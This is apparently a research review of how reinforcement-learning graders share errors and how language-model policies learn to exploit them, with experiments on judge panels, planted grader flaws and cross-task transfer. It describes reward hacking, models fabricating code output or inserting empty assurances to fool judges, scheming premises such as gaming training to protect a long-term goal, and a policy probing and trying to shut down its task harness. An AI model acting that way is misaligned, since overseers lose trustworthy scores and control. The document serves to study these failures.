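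$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

If a response gets one score at the end and there is no discounting, every action in it has the same return. The two types then behave identically, so training can't favour one over the other. Their behaviour can differ if the developer rewards separate steps.

The third type acts to influence how the model behaves once people are using it, even when that reduces its reward. It is harder to detect because in an honest test it would turn down the reward to avoid discovery. Developers might produce it by accident, since repeatedly training away visible reward-seeking may leave the motivations that are harder to see.

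*Fitness-Seekers* also mentions a goal that GRPO in particular could encourage: scoring well relative to the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, so an answer benefits when the others score badly. A policy with this goal would therefore benefit from sabotaging the other answers if it ever could.

A diverse set of graders might make the policy more likely to pursue the score. That might not determine which of these goals the policy has, because each could lead to the same behaviour on every training task.

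### What scheming needs in addition

A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily a schemer. Getting from a policy that satisfies whichever grader is present to one that games training for the sake of later power takes several further premises:

- The policy has a goal that extends beyond the current episode. A grader that scores single episodes doesn't require one.
- The policy understands that its developers could change that goal or decide not to deploy it.
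- It concludes that scoring well now will protect the goal or give it more influence later. This could be false, since training might alter the goal even if the policy scores well.
- The policy keeps reasoning this way throughout training and acts on it when an opportunity arises.

The last premise is less secure than it may appear. A schemer has to represent reward as mattering only because it serves another goal. If reward and that goal never conflict during training, this representation never improves the score, so it may fade and leave a policy that simply seeks reward.

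However, many long-term goals would give a policy a reason to score well, while few goals amount to seeking reward for its own sake. Some researchers take this as a reason to expect schemers. Critics reply that the number of possible goals is weak evidence without knowing which ones neural networks tend to learn.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that reward hacking would have to encourage the specific kind of behaviour that favours schemers, and that most current reward hacks don't. Partly for these reasons, its author lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25 to about 15 per cent. The estimate applies to the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold, and the author isn't as optimistic about vastly superhuman systems.

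One experiment suggests that reward-seeking can develop without the other premises. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. According to the company's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by Schoen, the model took actions it expected to score well on the current episode, even when they were harmful or deceptive. Anthropic saw no sign that it sought reward beyond the episode. Because the researchers chose training data that rewarded hacking, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. It also doesn't rule out that longer tasks would produce longer-term goals.

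A reward-seeking model could also acquire such goals after training, when a grader that scores only training episodes would not detect the change. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy of a model, perhaps working on an unusually ambitious task, might adopt a long-term goal and spread it to other copies through shared memory.

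## How much error do different graders share?

Whether a varied mix protects the intended task depends partly on how much error its graders share. Most available measurements come from panels of language-model judges, because researchers can give every judge the same items and compare their mistakes.

### Panels of language-model judges

Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6.

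All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. Nine independent judges, each right about 68 per cent of the time, would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

Some pairs are harder than others, which makes judges err together even if they share no bias. To test how much this mattered, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation fell to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of the original correlation. The judges also tended to err in the same direction. On the pairs that all nine got wrong, about half of the mistakes were labeling a pair a contradiction when people had not, although only a sixth of the human labels were contradictions.

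Unreliable human labels could inflate the correlation, especially where people split almost evenly. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used a task closer to training, choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.51 independent judges. Three of the strongest commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had an error correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.41 independent judges.

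In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had judges check whether product listings supported statements about the products, such as their colour. They used seven models with three prompts each, and the resulting 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families. The formula for the effective number gives 2.3 for seven judges with one prompt each, so the other 14 configurations added only about 0.3.

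| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choice between two responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strongest models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong and small models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
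| Scarinci and colleagues, product listings | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The Amazon correlation may be too low. An expert reviewed a label only when the panel's majority disagreed with the program that had generated it, which happened in 11 per cent of cases. A mistake shared by the program and most of the judges therefore usually counted as a correct answer. An audit of 400 unreviewed labels found 12 such mistakes, but none among the 100 on which all 21 configurations had agreed. So unanimity was much more reliable here than in Kohli's study, perhaps because one can usually tell from a listing whether a product is silver.

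The studies compared different kinds of same-family judges, which may be why they seem to disagree about model families. Amazon's were one model with different prompts, whereas Kohli's were different models from one company. Kohli found that judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, by 0.05, and that each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Using judges from several companies therefore helps somewhat but doesn't make their errors independent.

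### Accurate judges and shared error

The small open models appear independent partly because they are poor judges. They chose the better response only 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent, and random guesses don't correlate with each other. The three commercial models were right 92 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

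Correlation measures the shared part of judges' errors as a fraction of their total error, which shrinks as judges improve, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more shared error. Multiplying the correlation by the variance of a judge's errors gives a rough estimate of the size of the shared part. For this comparison, each small model used one prompt.

| Judges and test set | Accuracy | Error variance | Correlation | Shared variance |
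|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, RewardBench | 66% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Strongest models, RewardBench | 92% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.041 |
| Small models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.066 |
| Strongest models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.124 |

On RewardBench, a general set of preference comparisons, the stronger judges had much less individual error than the weaker ones but about as much shared error. On the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, they had nearly twice as much shared error, though flawed reference labels could also produce this result. Stronger judges therefore don't clearly reduce shared error. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 400 and 300 comparisons, respectively.

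The errors of strong and small models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07. Combining six strong judges with five small ones raised the effective number of judges to 3.8. Yet this panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three strongest models alone. Adding judges with different errors doesn't improve a panel if those judges are wrong too often.

Judges with different designs also make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasoning, with three language-model judges on 5,003 decisions. The language-model judges repeated 96.0 per cent of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5 per cent of the other's. They would have repeated about half if the errors were independent.

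Part of this agreement might not matter in training. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, one decision model and all three language-model judges gave lower scores than the human raters did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that nobody had written down. Lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount has no effect in GRPO.

The main evidence against high overlap comes from longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three strong commercial judges checking research and programming work against rubrics. On average, the judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent in research and 20.6 per cent in programming. In programming, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strict and permissive judges are unlikely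 to make the same mistake, because strict judges mostly err by failing good work and permissive ones by passing bad work.

Judges' errors can overlap little and still be correlated. If two judges each erred independently on 20 per cent of items, both would be wrong on 11 per cent of the items that either got wrong. At that error rate, overlaps of 16.1 and 20.6 per cent would correspond to correlations of about 0.10 and 0.18. These are well below Kohli's 0.39 but would still limit a panel of any size to between six and ten effective judges.

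### Graders of different kinds

A training mix also contains answer checkers and test suites, whose errors are often quite different from a judge's. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many studies, and some of those rates appear below.

| Grader | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
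| Weak judge with medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge with science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| AceMath-7B, a mathematics reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Test suites often approve wrong programs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker given several attempts found a known wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, compared with 18.4 per cent given a single attempt. These rates come from deliberately searching for wrong fixes that pass, so they aren't comparable with the error rates in the table.

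Graders of the same type can err in different directions, some too strict and others too lenient. The mathematics reward model in the table mostly rejects correct work, unlike the language-model verifier. Tests written by people tend to be too lenient, but when researchers had a language model write replacements, 61.9 per cent were defective and rejected the reference solution. *Veritas* (2026) reports the same contrast for tasks that an AI agent carries out with tools, where generated verifiers are mainly too strict and official ones tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends on what a grader checks and who built it.

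Errors in opposite directions are some evidence against a single flaw that all graders share. If every grader were too lenient for the same reason, rule-based checkers should approve wrong answers too, but on MATH-500 the checker approved no wrong answers. Graders also make errors for different reasons. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that generated tests for software fixes often could not separate good fixes from bad ones, while model-based verifiers could rely on superficial cues.

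However, graders with opposite errors can still reward the same habit. Suppose 60 per cent of responses are correct and the policy starts to present its final answers in a tidy standard format. An answer checker now rejects 5 per cent of correct answers instead of 10 per cent, which raises its average score by 0.03. A judge treats the tidiness as a sign of competence and approves 35 per cent of wrong answers instead of 30 per cent, which raises its average score by 0.02. Both graders reward the format, although it makes the checker more accurate and the judge less accurate.

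Different kinds of graders can also share flaws because of the software around them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 147 environments and, every one to three days, searched its behaviour for reward hacks. In 60 environments, the model could see some form of the reference answer, most often because the feedback or an error message included it. No other type of reward hack on their list affected more than 16 environments.

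This is the best available count of how often one flaw recurs in a real training mix. A model that habitually looked for the answer in the feedback could have raised its score in 41 per cent of the environments, including some whose graders were exact rules. The count doesn't show how much the score would have risen in each environment, and the researchers fixed these leaks as they found them.

### Why panel figures don't transfer to a mix

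A panel correlation measures how often two judges err on the same item. In a mix, each item has only one grader, so there are no pairs of errors to correlate. The graders can share only a reaction to a feature that appears in responses across tasks, such as confident wording. A panel correlation is a poor guide to how strong those reactions are.

The correlation between judges' errors can overstate how much shared error a policy can exploit across tasks. If all nine judges in a panel have the same false belief about a rare disease, their errors correlate, but the policy can't exploit that belief to raise its score on programming or banking tasks.

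The correlation between judges can also fail to reveal a shared reaction that matters. Suppose two judges each overrate confident responses by 0.1, half of all responses are confident, and each judge's errors have a variance of 1. The variance due to confidence is then $0.1^2 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$, so this bias adds only that much to the correlation between the judges. No ordinary panel study would detect so small an increase. Yet in the earlier example with 400 tasks, a shared reaction of 0.1 was enough to make training almost certain to favour the habit.

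Training compares responses to the same prompt, whereas many panel studies compare errors across prompts. Gupta and Joshi report that *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 among one checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem, though the difficulty of the problems may explain part of the correlation. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight attempts, the policy learns nothing from the mistake. Studies in which judges choose between two responses to one prompt also compare responses within a prompt, as training does. Their effective numbers range from 1.4 to 3.8 and are no more reassuring than those from the other studies.

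Finally, the panels contain only language models, but many of the graders in a mix may be rules. A proof checker's score doesn't depend on how confident a response sounds, so including one lowers the average reaction to confident wording but doesn't penalize such wording. If the 13 language-model judges in NVIDIA's library overrated a feature by 0.3 and the feature didn't affect the other 21 graders' scores, the average reaction with equal weights would be 0.11. The rules would stop the policy from using the feature only if it also made the policy's answers worse.

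### A proposed measurement for a mix

The measurement proposed below would fit a mix better, but no published study appears to have carried it out across training environments.

We can measure how each grader reacts to a feature that the policy could add to responses in most environments, such as a confident ending. In each environment, we take a sample of the policy's responses and make a second version of each that has the feature but is otherwise equally good. We then score both versions with that environment's own grader. The grader's reaction is the average difference between the two versions' scores, in standard deviations of the scores within a group.

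Write $x_{f,e}$ for the reaction to feature $f$ in environment $e$, and split it into two parts:

$$x_{f,e} = m_f + v_{f,e}$$

Here $m_f$ is the mean reaction across environments and $v_{f,e}$ is the rest. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $v_{f,e}$, the counterpart of a panel's error correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\overline{m_f^2}}{\overline{m_f^2} + s^2}$$

where the bar denotes an average over features. A value near zero would mean that each grader has its own preferences, while a larger value would mean that the same features tend to raise scores everywhere.

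For a single feature, the result may be inconclusive. If the spread is 0.5 and there are 21 environments with separate graders, the standard error of the mean is $0.5/\sqrt{21}$, or about 0.11. A measured mean of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. It would still describe the average push in that mix, but it wouldn't show that graders in general share the preference.

Testing many features solves this problem. Without any shared reactions, the means for fifty unrelated features should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the typical shared reaction is 0.1, the standard deviation should be about 0.15. Fifty features are enough to distinguish these two cases, provided the sample from each environment is large enough to keep random error in the scores small. Researchers could repeat the calculation separately for judges, tests and rules, and for environments that use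 the same judge model.

The hardest step is keeping quality constant, and a method from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) would help. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote it again without the feature, so that both versions carried the side effects of rewriting. The study tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness on four reward models and three language-model judges, and people compared 100 pairs for each feature.

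The graders shared clear preferences. The language-model judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people did so about half the time. Reward models disagreed with people most often about jargon and vagueness. But all four reward models had learned from the same preference data, and every test used chatbot questions, so the results don't show whether the preferences would recur across a mix of tasks.

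Other work suggests that graders' reactions will vary with the task. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for superficial features that predicted the preferred response in separate parts of a benchmark for reward models. Apologetic refusals were a very strong predictor in the safety part, and length was a weak predictor in another part. None of 95 candidate features predicted the preferred response in the part on following precise instructions. But a refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, so some of these differences reflect the quality of the responses rather than grading error.

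For tasks that involve tools, *VerifierBench* (2026) includes 840 cases that change only formatting or other irrelevant details of a correct result, and 504 that reach a correct result by an unusual route. It tests generated verifiers one at a time, but developers could build similar cases for each environment in a training mix and compare how the graders score them.

Two limitations would remain. Researchers can test only the features they think of, and a policy may find others. The graders' reactions may also change as the policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong responses that a verifier caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing them became stronger. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurement on responses from later in training.

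## Does optimization find the shared error?

Graders can share an error that no policy learns to exploit, so to learn how shared errors affect training, researchers have to optimize something against flawed graders and compare the score with true quality. Most such experiments have used a panel of graders or a single task, but one from November 2026 varies how widely a flaw is shared.

### Panels

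Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each of three tasks. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but they disagreed much more about responses that optimization had favoured, especially when their pretraining differed.

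Panels of five reward models did better than single reward models, and panels whose members differed in pretraining did better than panels with shared pretraining. In one test of best-of-$K$ selection, a larger reward model compared the selected summary of each post with one from the starting policy. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 per cent when a panel with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when the panel's members differed in pretraining.

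Five flaws remained in every panel because all its members shared them. Policies trained to be helpful in conversation wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of those in the preference data were lists. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote very short summaries and left out numbers.

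Length therefore rose on one summarization task and fell on the other. In a mix of the two, writing more on both tasks would gain reward on the first and lose it on the second. So an error that every grader on a panel shares can still be independent across the tasks in a mix. But a policy that can distinguish the two tasks could learn to write more on the first and less on the second.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model being trained judged its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, as the model filled its solutions with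 empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the policy itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, as expected if independent errors cancel, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The policy had found wording that most of the judges approved.

Rentschler and Roberts found that a different remedy worked. Accuracy stayed stable when they gave the judge the correct answer on 10 per cent of the prompts, and doing so on only 1 per cent still prevented most of the damage. This resembles a mix of accurate and flawed graders in which the policy has no information about which one is scoring its answer.

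The logarithmic reward may explain why so few accurate verdicts were enough. Raising the probability the judge gives an answer from 90 to 99 per cent adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If an accurate judge gives a wrong answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, the reward is −9.2. One such prompt in a hundred can therefore affect the total reward about as much as the other 99 combined. With scores of 0 and 1, an accurate grader on 1 per cent of prompts would have much less influence.

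Afrin and Shihab, who bound how much best-of-$K$ selection can exploit a panel's error, also tested real panels. A small model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and every possible panel drawn from five judges picked a winner. Compared with single judges, the full panel raised the winner's average quality by 0.028, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Its scores overstated the winner's quality by 0.107 less, so the panel improved the accuracy of the scores more than the choice of answer.

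None of the five alternatives to the plain average, including weighting judges by the covariance of their errors, selected clearly better answers. Even the full panel chose a correct answer on only 10 per cent of the test problems, although about 37 per cent had a correct answer among their 32 candidates. The model solved only 3 per cent of problems on a single attempt, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

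### Planted errors in arithmetic

With real judges, it is hard to tell which error the policy exploited, so Egashira and colleagues started with an exact checker and added the errors themselves. They trained two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and tested them on 500 new sums.

| Grader during training | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
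| Exact checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mainly slowed learning, as earlier work on random noise would suggest. Rewarding the word "Certainly" and rewarding the word "python" were flaws of the same kind, but they had very different effects. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its responses and kept calculating correctly. Once almost every response contained the word, almost every response got full reward, so the policy had little left to learn from. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

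The direction of an error also mattered. In another experiment, the grader approved near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet accuracy was lower than when it accepted near misses on both sides. A one-sided error pushes every answer the same way, whereas errors on both sides don't favour overestimates or underestimates.

### Conditional advantage

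To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$ as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the pattern and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that an exact checker would give response $y_i$. It is positive if responses with the pattern are correct more often than others. They trained OLMo3-7B many times, each time with a grader that approved any response containing a particular three-word phrase. The table gives four examples.

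| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers as "Reason step by", but it was rarer and did not spread. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even when they were fairly rare, because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning. They did moderate damage, since the policy could then earn full reward without answering correctly.

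The same reasoning can be extended to a mix in which only some environments have the flaw. Suppose the policy applies a habit everywhere and all environments have equal weight. A share $s$ of them always approves responses with the habit, and the graders are otherwise exact. If $a_0$ is the policy's accuracy without the habit and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the habit raises the average score when

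$$s + (1-s)\,a_1 > a_0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s > \frac{a_0-a_1}{1-a_1}$$

| Accuracy lost through the habit | Share of environments needed if the policy is right 60% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any |
| 2 points | 5% | 17% |
| 10 points | 20% | 50% |
| 30 points | 43% | 75% |
| All of it | 60% | 90% |

As in the example with 400 tasks, variety protects well against very harmful habits but hardly at all against harmless ones. The protection also grows as the policy improves, because honest work then earns more reward. A habit that increased reward early in training may stop doing so later, provided the policy has not already lost the ability to do the task.

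Two further experiments by Egashira and colleagues roughly fit this calculation. In one, an exact checker replaced the flawed grader on some training steps. Using the checker on one step in ten largely restored accuracy for "Certainly" but only delayed the collapse for "python". Using it on every other step prevented the collapse. In most runs, the rewarded habit persisted alongside correct reasoning.

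In the other, the grader approved "python" only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it. By the formula, using the word should have increased reward at first, when the policy was right only about a fifth of the time, so the policy's reasoning presumably improved before it could learn to rely on the word. "Certainly" did less damage as the grader approved it less reliably, but Egashira and colleagues don't report that the policy stopped exploiting it.

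A word might win approval at random half the time, or every time in half of the environments. The policy can't predict random approval, but it may recognise the environments where the word always works. If it does, it could use the word only there, and the formula would no longer apply.

### Varying how widely a flaw is shared

Unlike these studies, *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) varied how many tasks share a flaw, though on a very small scale. The task was 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer, such as a two-digit number that is not correct for any of the 64. In one condition every problem had its own wrong answer, in another all 64 shared the same one, and other conditions fell in between. The number of grader errors was the same in every condition.

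The policy was a network with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for the researchers to calculate the probability of every possible answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of its approved answers were wrong. The table shows the change in this figure after training, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | The same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
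|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, smaller steps | −10 | +3 |
| Exact gradients, larger steps | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10 | +66 |

Training suppressed the isolated flaws. It strongly amplified the shared flaw except with smaller steps, when the average change could have been due to chance. Even then, accuracy ended at 84 per cent with the shared flaw, compared with 97 per cent with isolated flaws.

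In a control experiment, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems that shared a flaw then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems had the same flaw, the separate copies became less likely to exploit it and reached 96 per cent accuracy. The effect therefore came from the shared parameters, which are also the only thing that environments in a mix have in common.

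Their theory gives a simple approximation for how the odds of a wrong answer $h$ against the correct answer $g$ change during training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(g)} \approx \kappa\,\pi(h)\,(u-\bar V)$$

Here $u$ is the share of problems that accept $h$, $\bar V$ is the share of the policy's answers that the grader approves, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly an update on one problem affects the same answer on another. Each problem that accepts $h$ makes it more likely on all the others, while each rejection makes it less likely. This agrees with the last row of the earlier table, where a habit that always leads to wrong answers has to succeed in a larger share of environments than honest work does.

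In practice, the turning point was much lower. Training with GRPO amplified a flaw when more than about 27 per cent of the problems shared it, although the policy was usually right by the end. This is probably because the starting policy rarely gave the wrong answer on problems where it would be marked wrong, so training had few chances to penalize it.

Li and colleagues tested this with a starting policy that gave the wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Training then suppressed the wrong answers even when graders accepted them on half of the problems. Variety among graders protects best against tricks that the policy also tries on problems where those tricks fail.

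Another experiment compared two ways of repairing a grader. Both removed the same number of errors, but one removed an error common to all problems and the other removed isolated errors. Accuracy was higher after removing the common error, by 8 points with smaller steps and 38 points with larger ones. An audit that only counted errors would have rated the two repairs equally.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training treats shared and isolated errors differently. The problems influenced one another even though a network of this size could easily memorize 64 products. But the problems were all multiplications, and a language model may separate mathematics from banking far more readily than this network separated one multiplication from another. The researchers also planted the wrong answers, and a shared error was the same string each time it appeared. Step size mattered a great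 deal, since the largest steps amplified even isolated errors.

### Errors about single answers and kinds of question

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied how far errors spread in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions or said "I don't know", which earned half a point. In one experiment, the grader accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers. After training, the grader approved 83 to 85 per cent of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35 per cent of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

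On trivia questions, the policy had memorized each error separately, whereas training in the multiplication experiment had suppressed isolated errors. One likely reason is that a particular wrong answer to a trivia question rarely comes up on other questions, so nothing elsewhere discourages it. Independent errors cancel only if the policy tries the same behaviour in several places. Otherwise they may persist where they arose, without spreading.

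Grading errors about a kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. The training set contained twelve questions about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict language-model judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known that were not in the training set, such as Yugoslavia's, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. Yue and Vance also took a grader about as strict as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers, which raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 per cent.

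A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this. At the same strictness, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies trained on it gave up 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals. When one judge rejected a correct answer, others usually did too. The losses depended on strictness. At its default threshold, the first judge caused none, but the policies trained on it also didn't learn to admit ignorance.

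Preferences about form spread furthest. A grader that rewarded long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. This suggests that habits form at three levels: a single answer, a recognisable kind of question, and a style that fits any response. An error can therefore affect many environments if it concerns style, or stay within one if it concerns the subject.

### Whether the policy finds the flaw

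Training can amplify a shared error only if the policy sometimes exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. For each known type of empty or misleading answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

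The number of steps before exploitation began was also roughly inversely proportional to this product. If the same relation held for a mix of environments, exploiting a flaw in one of 21 equally weighted environments would be rewarded 1/21 as often as exploiting a flaw in all of them, and exploitation would take about 21 times as many steps to begin. This assumes that the policy produces the pattern equally often in every environment and learns it as one habit.

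All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a false approval is often the only reward in its group. This gave false approvals about 2.6 times the advantage they had on easy problems. When training mixes environments, flaws in the hardest ones may therefore influence the policy more than their share of the data suggests.

Lyu and colleagues had to add the misleading answers to the policy's earlier training because it almost never produced them on its own. Without these additions, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar result in a programming task with a planted flaw. Most ordinary models didn't learn to exploit the flaw, but all of them did within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 per cent of which showed the exploit.

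### Evidence from real mixes

Reports on real mixes show that variety doesn't prevent exploitation. *Maco-RL* describes an early mixed-task run in which the policy used exposed solutions in 12.33 per cent of its attempts in one programming environment. These attempts made up 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward there, so the flaw supplied a large part of what training reinforced in that environment. The report has no run on that environment alone, so the mix may have made the problem better or worse.

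Zarov and colleagues trained a policy on 147 environments and discovered many types of fault from its attempts before they found them in the code. In 25 environments, the policy also probed the system that ran the task, for example by trying to shut down parts of it. Their counts don't show whether the policy learned to exploit widely shared faults faster than isolated ones.

### The experiment still missing

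No published study appears to have varied how many environments share a flaw while training a language model on a real mix of environments. Such an experiment could use 40 environments from different fields, all with exact checkers. Researchers would add one flaw to each checker, making it also approve any response with a particular feature, such as a certain closing sentence. In one condition, each environment would reward a different feature. In the others, groups of 5, 10, 20 or all 40 environments would reward the same feature.

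The number of flaws would be the same in every condition. The features would have to be equally common in the starting policy's responses, since their initial frequency affects which flaws the policy finds. After training, the researchers would count how often each feature appears in environments that reward it, in those that don't, and in new ones with exact checkers. The four views predict different results, shown here for a feature that slightly lowers accuracy.

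| View | Feature rewarded in 1 environment | Feature rewarded in 20 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Many graders act as one | Disappears | Spreads to all 40 and to new environments |
| Variety protects the task | Disappears | Stays rare because it competes with good work |
| Separate habits | Persists in that environment only | Persists in those 20 only |
| Reward-seeking | Appears where the policy can infer the flaw | Appears where the policy can infer the flaw, including in new environments |

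The formula above also gives a threshold that can be tested. If the policy is right 60 per cent of the time and the feature lowers accuracy by 10 points, using the feature in every environment should raise average reward once more than 8 of the 40 environments reward it. If use of the feature rises gradually as that number grows, with no marked change near 8, that would count against the simple averaging argument.

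Two controls would help to interpret the result. Training a separate copy of the policy on each environment would show what happens without shared parameters, as it did for multiplication. Rewriting the prompts to look alike across fields would show whether the policy keeps its habits separate by recognising the environment. The researchers would also need to repeat each condition at several step sizes and training lengths, because separate habits may appear only after a general one has spread.

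## Does gaming learned on one task spread to others?

Transfer experiments offer a partial test of the four views. Researchers train a model on one task with a flawed grader, then measure how often it games a different task it wasn't trained on. If models learn a separate habit for each kind of task, gaming should stay within the kind of task where the model learned it. If gaming spreads to unrelated tasks, the model has learned something more general, though several things could produce the same spread.

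### Spread from one graded task to another

An early experiment, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions that rewarded familiar kinds of gaming, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every prompt and then learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. Four other sets, kept out of training, offered opportunities for more serious gaming. By the end, the model gamed these unseen sets 2.6 times as often as before, although the increase ranged from 1 percentage point on one set to 19 on another. It also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated.

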